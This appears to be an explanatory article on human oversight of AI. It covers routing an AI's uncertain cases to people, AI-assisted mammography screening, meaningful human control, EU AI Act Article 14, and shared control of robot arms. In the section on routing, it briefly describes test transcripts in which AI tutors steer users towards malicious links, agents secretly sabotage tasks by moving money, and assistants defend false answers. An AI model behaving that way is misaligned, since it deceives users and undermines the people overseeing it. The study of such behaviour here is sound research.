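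Poor self-knowledge can also lead people to rely on AI too little. The same review describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overrated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken. People who have already adopted the AI's answer may instead mistake its knowledge for their own. Their misplaced confidence is partly a result of relying on AI, and may then discourage them from checking.

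Low confidence gives people some warning that an answer may be wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards, the odds that people with access to the chatbot were right rose 22% for every 10-point increase in their confidence. But they were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong as on those where it was set to be right. Someone who checked only when they felt unsure would therefore have had little more reason to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones.

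## Can the cases where people know better than the AI be sent to people?

Some of these cases can be sent to people, but the gains so far are small. Sending people the cases on which the AI was least confident made fact-checking 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone in two separate experiments. Across a wider mix of tasks, it added only 0.4 points. People are bad at noticing which AI answers are doubtful, and this method doesn't rely on them to do so.

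### How routing works

An AI's raw confidence is often too high or too low, so the designer of a routing system first calibrates it, using a set of cases with known answers. The designer checks how often the AI was right at each level of raw confidence and replaces the raw confidence with that share. If the AI was right on 70% of the cases where it reported 90% confidence, a reported 90% becomes 70%.

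The designer then picks the confidence threshold below which cases go to people. The gain over using the AI for everything is

s × (h − a)

where s is the share of cases that go to people, h is the share of those that people get right, and a is the share of them that the AI would have got right.

A higher threshold sends people more cases, but the AI is usually right more often on the added cases than on those already sent, so people's advantage over it shrinks. The best threshold is roughly where people and the AI are equally accurate on the added cases. Designers usually find it by trying many values on cases with known answers. They then need new cases to measure the gain, because the value that did best on the first set probably did so partly by chance.

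### Fact-checking a chatbot

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given to real users. The task was to say whether each sentence was accurate. The correct label was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for each one, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, dropped the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, and this confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

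The human raters were 475 online workers without special training in fact-checking, who were individually right 75.1% of the time. On average, five or six people rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences. The table compares that vote with the AI on either side of 62% confidence, the threshold Jain and colleagues chose. The middle row can be calculated from the other two.

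| | AI | People's majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 280 sentences at or below 62% confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 sentences | 92% | 82% |
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The sentences the AI was unsure about were harder for people too, but people's accuracy fell by 11 points and the AI's by 32. Routing relies on this kind of difference. These 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. This was significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012).

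Jain and colleagues chose the threshold and measured the gain on the same sentences, which they acknowledge is a key limitation. A range of thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one exact value. Later groups of raters produced similar gains at 62%, but with the same sentences and AI verdicts, so their results don't show that the threshold would suit new material.

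### What to show people on the doubtful cases

The raters had worked on those 280 sentences without help. Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could still be useful to people on the sentences where it did worst. They ran ten experiments at the same time, each with about 72 people who took part in no other. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the average scores of individual raters for three of the groups:

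| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasons and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is worked out from the other figures in its row.)

Reasons and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy so much when it was wrong that overall they did not do significantly better than with no help. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

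Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence, without reasons or quotations, also made them less accurate where the AI was wrong (p = 0.042), even though the confidence shown was never above about 62%. People who saw only the search results did about as well as those with no help. So did people who saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it.

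The difference probably arises because a quotation is useful whichever verdict is right. A reader can compare it with the sentence, even if the AI ​​drew the wrong conclusion from a sound source. The reasons argue for one verdict, which was wrong for four in ten of these sentences. This fits the results with mazes and biographies, where explanations reduced overreliance if they made the answer easier to check.

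The harm from reasons and verdicts is well established (p < 0.001), but the benefit of quotations is less certain. Quotations were the only one of nine forms of help that produced a significant improvement (p = 0.023), and that result would not remain significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other forms.

It is also unclear whether people did better because of what the quotations contained. Every form of help slowed people down, so they may have done better because they took more care. However, a bonus for accuracy also slowed people down without significantly improving their overall scores, which is evidence against this explanation.

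The bonus doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right, yet people who saw reasons and verdicts still did much worse when the AI was wrong. Higher pay had reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks. Effort may help more reliably in a maze, where anyone who traces the path will find the error, than in a web search, which may not settle the question.

### When raters get better

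The highest accuracy that Jain and colleagues report is 91.3%, 2 points above the 89.3% from routing to unaided people (p = 0.001). To get it, they collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations, and again took a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences.

However, the unaided ratings came from the study's first wave, while the new ratings came from a later wave open to everyone who had already taken part. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

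A third wave tested people with and without help over the same period. By then, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences individually, up from 75.1%. With majority votes and the same threshold, routing gave these results:

| What people saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasons and verdicts | 89.3% |
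| The same, with reasons, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone, but the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). When the AI's confidence was left out, the drop was not significant.

Jain and colleagues think the raters had improved through experience with this task and similar ones. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a rater who would otherwise be right 74% of the time loses more accuracy by following a verdict that is right 60% of the time. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff could therefore adopt one that makes its experienced staff less accurate.

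### A wider mix of tasks

Fact-checking may be unusually well suited to routing. In May 2026, Xu, Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources. These included expert-level science questions, reasoning puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and 420 online workers supplied the human answers.

Xu and colleagues left one source out of the routing test because the AI scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, then tested the routing rules on the other 952. This split avoids the main weakness of the DeepMind study. On those 952 items, the AI scored 68.9% and people's majority vote scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items, over the AI alone.

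More elaborate rules hardly helped. One sent an item to people only if they were confident and the AI was not. Another did so only if the AI's confidence was below the threshold and no higher than people's. Both scored 69.3%, compared with 69.2% for a plain threshold.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items (the complementarity region), so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Routing achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain, because the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which items should go to people.

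The clearest improvement was on factual questions that required a web search, the task most like the DeepMind one. Routing raised accuracy on these from 86.7% to 88.3%, again a gain of 1.6 points, but here that is only three more correct answers out of 180.

### Confidence that carries no information

The deception tasks show how routing can fail completely. People and the AI had to say whether the AI behaviour shown in three sets of transcripts was suspicious. In the first set, an AI tutor might be trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as click on a suspicious link. In the second, an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its job, for example by moving money to an unauthorised account. In the third, an assistant might be defending false answers to factual questions.

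A useful way to judge a confidence score is by its AUROC, which is how often the score is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score gives 1, and a coin toss gives 0.5. On a mixed sample of 191 items, the best of the 39 measures that Xu and colleagues tried reached 0.81. On the deception tasks, every measure was close to 0.5. Calibration can't fix this, because it only changes the number the AI reports at each level of confidence.

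People were also sometimes right on these tasks when the AI was wrong. On the tutor transcripts, people's majority vote was right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. The cases that only people got right usually involved social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the user towards finding a researcher's email address, while those that only the AI got right involved technical dangers, such as a harmful link presented as an educational resource.

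A system could therefore send cases to people by type of threat instead of by the AI's confidence. But Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading through the disagreements afterwards, and haven't tested such a system.

The overall gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from zero in this study. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of that size, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no gain. They had planned to detect an effect the size of DeepMind's, which they calculated would take about 1,500 items, but only 952 were left for the final test.

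The raters were also not experts, although some of the questions were written for experts. Xu and colleagues let them consult other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on them exclusively. Using these tools may have made their mistakes more like the AI's and the complementarity region smaller.

### Two candidate answers, or a task in parts

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the items on which the AI was least confident. One was to show the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items of this kind, the AI alone was right 37.7% of the time. Individual people scored as follows:

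| | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| With two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

The improvement was significant where the AI was right (p = 0.006) but not where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, and people did adopt an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But they did no worse on those items than people without help, so there was no overreliance by the comparison Jain and colleagues used. Instead, people seem to have missed a chance to improve. In some puzzles and science questions, the AI's second suggestion was right, but people seemed to fixate on the first.

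The help also made no difference to the system as a whole. With two candidate answers, the best routing rule again scored 69.3%.

The other method split each question into parts, about nine on average. The AI answered the parts it was at least 80% confident about, people had to answer the rest, and the AI then assembled a final answer. This suited questions that require several separate facts. On 20 such questions, the majority vote rose from 9 right answers to 11. On 16 questions about long stories, the majority vote rose from 6 right answers to 10. But the AI answered nearly all the parts of those questions itself, and it also got 10 of them right when working alone.

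On 12 graduate-level science questions, the number of right answers fell from 6 to 1. Most of the questions required considering several constraints at once, and on some the AI was confidently wrong about the parts.

The method produced no right answers on the 17 deception items. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split this into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people reviewing the parts had no reason to consider it. Across all 122 items, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.5%. The samples for each type of task are very small, but the gardening example shows a fault in the method that a larger sample wouldn't remove.

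### Which statements to automate

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) offer a way to choose the threshold that accounts for how people react to what they see. They had people judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. People could search the web, earned money for accuracy and learned the right answer after each statement.

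Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. An AI that always picks the likelier answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people get right when they are told x. The rule is to automate a statement if

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise to give it to a person. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, which gave an estimate of V at every value of x:

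| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone right | People told this probability right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People knew things the AI didn't when it was unsure, but when it was confident they would have done better just to copy it. People were more accurate than the AI when its probability for a statement was between 33% and 69%, so the best policy is to send those statements to people and automate the rest.

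Agarwal and colleagues then tested this policy and several others on 2,000 new people, which guards against a threshold that happened to suit the first group:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, on everything | – | 73.3% |
| People, on everything | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People, on everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, where the AI is unsure | No AI assessment | 74.7% |
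| People, where the AI is unsure | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Routing beat full automation by 1.6 points (p < 0.001), the same gain as in the first DeepMind result. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This is unsurprising, since people learn little from a probability near 50%. When people had to decide every statement, seeing the AI's probability added about 3.5 points, and a version with just three levels, like a traffic light, worked equally well.

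Both teams found that routing helps and that the AI's opinion adds little on the cases it is unsure about. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test quotations, so their results don't contradict the benefit Jain and colleagues found for beginners.

The DeepMind raters gave too much weight to wrong verdicts, while the participants in the economists' study gave the AI too little weight. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the harm from under-reliance came on statements where the AI was confident, which a routing system wouldn't send to people. The participants in the economists' study also saw only a probability, with no argument for either answer, whereas the DeepMind raters saw a verdict and an argument for it.

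Agarwal and colleagues traced the under-reliance mainly to people's overconfidence in what they found out themselves. Of the statements people rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In their model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

They also estimated the results with a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that got 86.4% of the statements right with web access. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But the predicted gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4, because people would be only slightly better than the AI on most of the statements they received. They calculated this without running a new experiment, assuming that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the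 same probability from GPT-4o.

Even the 86.4% may understate how good the model is. When the economists checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

### Scans that get a second reader

A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial called MASAI tested a related idea in practice, using an AI score to decide how many people look at each case. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University.

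This differs from confidence-based routing in two ways. A person reads every scan, however low its score. And a score of 10 means that the AI has found signs of cancer, not that it is unsure, so a second person reads the scans most likely to show cancer.

The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with no significant increase in false positives. AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%, which is about what the rule implies. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader, which makes an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2.

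Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't necessarily a benefit. The latest results, from January 2026, therefore cover interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. "Noninferior" means AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

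ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That fall was not statistically significant, however, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out. The evidence that screening caught a larger share of cancers is better. Standard reading caught 73.8% of them and AI-supported reading about 6.7 points more (p = 0.031), while both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

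AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, or perhaps never. Most of these extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European position paper treats as a sign of real benefit. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the second reader and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI group got both.

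A Norwegian comparison of two versions of the same AI suggests a limit to what better software can add. The older version, which the Swedish trial used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%, so the newer version was no better at flagging them. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of these missed cancers would have gone to a single reader.

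## When is a person in control of an AI-assisted decision?

A person is in control of an AI-assisted decision if she can change it, knows enough to tell when she should, and is able and willing to act on what she knows. A button to approve or refuse gives her only the power to change it. The other requirements are hardest to meet in difficult cases, where people also tend to rely on the AI most.

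A bank's loan officer might read an application, see an AI's score for the risk that the applicant won't repay, and grant or refuse the loan. Formally, she makes the decision, but whether she controls it depends on conditions that philosophers and lawyers have tried to define.

### Responding to reasons, and someone who understands

One account grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that someone can be "in the loop" without having much control. For example, a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause the outcome, but has too little information to influence it sensibly. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

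Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so if the relevant facts or reasons changed, its behaviour should change to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results on its test photographs, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A credit score that used an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for ability to repay could have the same fault. It might be right most of the time and still not change when the applicant's income doubled.

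Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose loan officers use a score that its developers know is unreliable for self-employed people. The developers assume the officers will allow for this. The officers know they are responsible for the loans, but think the score is reliable for everyone. The condition fails because no one person meets both requirements, even though nobody acted in bad faith.

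These conditions apply to the whole arrangement, so a bank could meet them while its loan officer has little control. The relevant reasons may be those of managers or legislators, and the person who understands the system may not be the loan officer. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a lender could satisfy both conditions while knowingly using the score to find people who would take on ruinous loans.

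A system can also follow a person's immediate reasons but not their longer-term ones, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out. For instance, a score that helps the officer clear today's queue may not help her lend to people who can afford to repay.

### What the loan officer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual who oversees the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she has:

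- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what her intervention would achieve.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what the role requires.

In their view, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job.

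Suppose the loan officer now has two applications. One is from a nurse with a steady salary and a long record of repaying loans. The other is from a self-employed baker with an irregular income, a poor score and a new contract to supply a hotel.

| | The nurse | The baker |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The officer can overrule the score | She still can, but making the case takes time she may not have |
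| Epistemic access | The score agrees with what she reads in the file | She can't tell whether the score takes the contract into account |
| Self-control | The decision needs little attention | The decision needs close attention, perhaps at the end of a long day |
| Fitting intentions | Approving the loan suits everyone | She may refuse because a refusal that follows the score is easier to defend |

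Difficulty most directly affects the knowledge condition. The officer has the same legal power to grant the baker's loan as she had to grant the nurse's, but she no longer knows when to use it. If few of the past borrowers used to build the score were bakers like this one, the developers may not know how reliable it is for him either, so tracing is in doubt. And if the score can't reflect the hotel contract, which is the best reason for lending to him, tracking fails too.

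Her other difficulties come partly from how the bank organises the work. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they have no good explanation. Officers are less likely to have one in hard cases, so a rule meant to make them careful could make them defer to the score where it most needs checking. Time pressure, exhaustion and conflicting roles can have a similar effect. For example, the person who is supposed to spot unfair refusals may also have to keep the bank's losses down.

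Sterz and colleagues' analysis is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides a little related evidence. In that study, people oversaw a system in which a drone crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. These results concern how responsible people feel and don't show whether having a meaningful choice helps them prevent crashes.

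Other applications are hard because the reasons support several options without making any of them best. Kozlovski (2025) discusses such choices in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Suppose the bank can fund either a café with modest, steady profits or a riskier workshop that would train young people. Two sensible officers could know all the facts and still disagree. If a score ranks the café higher, a choice about how much stability matters compared with training is already built into it, and the officer may never see that choice.

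An explanation may not restore her control in such a case. If the system cites the café's steady profits, it gives her a good reason to fund the café but no reason to prefer it to the workshop. Kozlovski worries that people who see no clear answer themselves will be discouraged from contesting the recommendation. One proposed remedy is for the system to make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the matter. That would make the system much less useful if such cases are common, and someone would still have to work out how it could recognise them.

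### Does more automation mean less control?

An older view treats control as whatever the machine leaves to the person. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer takes it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores them.

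The scale shows why the right to refuse is a poor measure of control. If the loan officer has to approve each loan, she is at about level 5. If the bank pays out automatically unless she objects within a minute, she is at level 6. She can refuse any loan under either arrangement, but under the second, the bank also pays out loans she was too busy to review.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and control as two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one, so a device can have a lot of both. A surgical robot automates a great deal but also lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. An airbag has high automation and low control because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation, and a mousetrap has little of either.

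For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman thinks designers should aim for high levels of both human control and automation, though he accepts that either can go too far. Automation went too far in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Human control can also be excessive, and a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting a car reduces it for good reason.

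His examples show that high automation and high control can coexist, but not how often designers can achieve both in work like lending. Unlike a surgeon, who can see where the blade is going, a loan officer can't see whether a borrower will repay.

Experiments suggest that there is often a trade-off. A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as monitoring an industrial process or controlling air traffic. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of the results. A correlation of 1 means that results always rose with automation, and −1 means that they always fell.

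| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what is happening | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance during normal operation and worse performance after a breakdown. The first finding is well established (p < 0.001). The evidence on breakdowns (p = 0.03) and awareness (p = 0.049) is weaker, and the result for workload could be due to chance.

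The trade-off looked sharper where automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. That suggests a bank should show its officers an estimate of risk and leave out the recommendation to grant or refuse. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on those two alone.

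A breakdown here means the automation stops and people have to do the task themselves. A loan officer faces this if the scoring system goes down, but not if it produces a wrong score that looks like any other. The correlations also don't account for the size of the effects, and most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data of this kind, including these 18 studies, can predict performance in complex workplaces.

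The meta-analysis doesn't refute Shneiderman either, because it compared more automation with less and wasn't designed to test systems that increase human control along with automation. The researchers checked whether clearer displays of what the automation was doing reduced the trade-off. They found no sign of this, but thought they had too few studies to rule it out.

### What Article 14 asks

Human oversight is also a legal requirement in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

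- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Under Article 26, organisations using such systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So the law requires much more than the power to override the system. A bank that let its loan officer override the score but gave her no way to learn what it leaves out would have trouble showing that she could interpret it correctly.

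This list covers most of Sterz and colleagues' own conditions, but they also find gaps. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law regulates what people do and not what they want. The list requires an understanding of the system's output but doesn't mention its input, which the officer needs to know about in the baker's case. It mentions over-reliance but not exhaustion or other psychological causes of poor oversight, and awareness of over-reliance may not be enough to prevent it. The requirement for something like a stop button is concrete, but the requirements for understanding are vague, and technical standards and courts will have to make them more precise.

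These rules do not apply to the loan officer yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

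Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private bank could therefore introduce a credit score in November 2027 and keep using it without complying with Article 14, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

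### Can people do what the law asks?

The main criticism of laws that require human oversight of government algorithms is that people can't reliably provide it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these laws do more harm than good, because agencies can justify adopting an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. The requirement creates a false sense of security, reduces scrutiny of the algorithm, and lets the agency avoid responsibility for the harm.

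The bank's managers might answer complaints about the score by pointing out that an officer reviews every application. If she has two minutes for each one and can't see what the score is based on, her review protects the bank's reputation more than it protects applicants. She may also take the blame for errors she had no real chance of finding.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but they don't think this is a reason to give it up. They cite studies in which operators caught errors by automated systems, and research on training and design that might help more operators do the same. On their account, an officer without time or information isn't providing effective oversight, so her failures don't show that effective oversight is impossible.

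That reply is partly fair, but people could also use it to excuse any failure after the fact. It answers Green only if someone checks, before relying on oversight, that the overseers meet the conditions. Green similarly wants evidence, before a policy depends on human oversight, that people can oversee the algorithm.

One way to check is to count how often overriding the AI improves a decision. Two of the routing experiments allow a rough count because participants had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the AI's answer chose the other one. On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' fact-checking AI was least confident, it was wrong about 40 times in 100. People who saw its reasons and verdicts corrected about 18 of those 40 errors and overturned about 8 of the 60 correct verdicts, so roughly two in three overrides were improvements.

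Agarwal and colleagues' participants did less well when they judged every statement, including those on which the AI was confident. They were a point less accurate than the AI alone, so their overrides did slightly more harm than good. The routing results would lead us to expect this contrast, but the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

A judge who overrides a risk score, or a loan officer who overrides a credit score, is harder to assess. Sterz and colleagues note that a high risk score can draw a judge's attention to the facts that fit it, so the score may already have shaped the decision. Many overrides also leave no outcome to check. If a judge jails a defendant whom the score rated as safe, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. The same is true of whether an applicant with a good credit score would have repaid a loan that the officer refused.

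The bank can therefore check the overrides that led to loans, but not those that led to refusals. To learn about the refusals, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people its officers wanted to turn down, and accept that some won't repay.

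## In shared control of robots, does stronger help cost the user control?

Stronger help usually makes people feel less in control of a robot, but it can make it easier for them to get what they want from it. When people used a robot arm to pick up food with a fork, they got the piece they wanted more often with strong help than with none, but felt less in control.

This question is easier to study with robots than with loans. Researchers can set the robot's share of control to an exact value, such as 25% or 75%. They can also ask a user which object she wants before she starts, so they know straight away whether the help served her. They can then compare her sense of agency, the feeling of causing and steering what happens, with her actual control. Actual control here includes choosing the goal and steering the movement, and a user can lose one without losing the other.

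### Blending two commands

A person with limited movement might steer a robot arm with a joystick while software helps. A common way to combine the two is blending:

command sent = (1 − a) × user's command + a × machine's command

The user steers alone when *a* is 0, and the machine steers alone when *a* is 1. The software usually infers which object the user wants and raises *a* as its confidence in that goal grows.

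Suppose a cup and a bottle stand on a table, both 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, with the cup 30 cm to the left and the bottle 30 cm to the right. The user wants the cup but pushes the joystick too far to the left. With a = 0.6, the commands combine as follows, in centimetres per second:

| | Sideways | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| User's command | 4 left | 3 |
| Machine's command if it infers the cup | 3 left | 4 |
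| **Blended command** | **3.4 left** | **3.6** |
| Machine's command if it infers the bottle | 3 right | 4 |
| **Blended command** | **0.2 right** | **3.6** |

If the software infers that she wants the cup, blending improves her aim from about 16 degrees off the direct route to about 6.5 degrees off.

If the software infers that she wants the bottle, the hand goes almost straight ahead while she pushes left. If she pushed directly left at the same speed, the hand would move left at only 0.2 cm per second. With a above 0.625, no push at that speed would move it left, so she could no longer choose the cup unless the software changed its inference.

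*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes two drawbacks of blending. Blending averages two commands without checking the result, so it can fail badly even when either command alone would have worked. If a vase stood between the cup and the bottle, the user's command and the machine's would both miss it, but the blended command would hit it. Blending also gives no help until the software is fairly sure of the goal, and by then the user may have done the hard part.

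The version of blending used for comparison measures confidence by how close the hand is to the nearest object. This could make a wrong inference worse, because a hand that drifts towards the bottle would get more help moving there.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues developed a method that helps while several goals are still possible. For each goal, the software works out what a movement would cost in time and distance if the robot then went on to that goal by the best route. It picks the movement m with the lowest average cost:

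minimise Σ p(g) × Q<sub>g</sub>(m)

Here p(g) is the probability that g is the user's goal, and Q<sub>g</sub>(m) is the cost of making movement m and then continuing to g.

If the cup and the bottle are equally likely, the sideways parts cancel out and the robot moves straight ahead, which brings it closer to both. If the cup becomes 80% likely, the machine's command in the example changes to 1.8 cm per second left and 4 cm per second forward. The robot adds this to the user's command without scaling hers down.

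The software calculates each goal's probability only from the user's joystick input. A push that would be a poor way to reach the bottle lowers the probability that the bottle is the goal. If the software also counted the robot's own contribution to the movement, a goal's probability would rise merely because the robot had moved toward it.

To keep the calculation fast, the software assumes that the goal will become known at the next moment, an approximation called hindsight optimization. As a result, the robot never moves just to test what the user wants. The method also assumes that the user has one fixed goal and that she steers as if the robot weren't helping.

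In the first test, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new method than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007) and tended to prefer it, although the difference in preference could be due to chance. One participant disliked feeling that the new method had "a mind of its own".

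Joystick recordings suggest why people disagreed. Some users who liked the new method let the robot do most of the task and corrected it when necessary. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. At least one of them still got the object faster with the new method than with blending, despite having less control over the route.

### A fork, three pieces of food and four methods

Javdani and colleagues then tried a harder task, eating with a robot arm. Interviews had shown that people who own assistive arms generally don't try this because it takes too much effort. Twenty-two able-bodied people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three pieces of food, and the robot then speared and served it. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so participants had to keep switching modes.

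Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, the new method and full autonomy. They said beforehand which piece they wanted, except under full autonomy, where the software chose.
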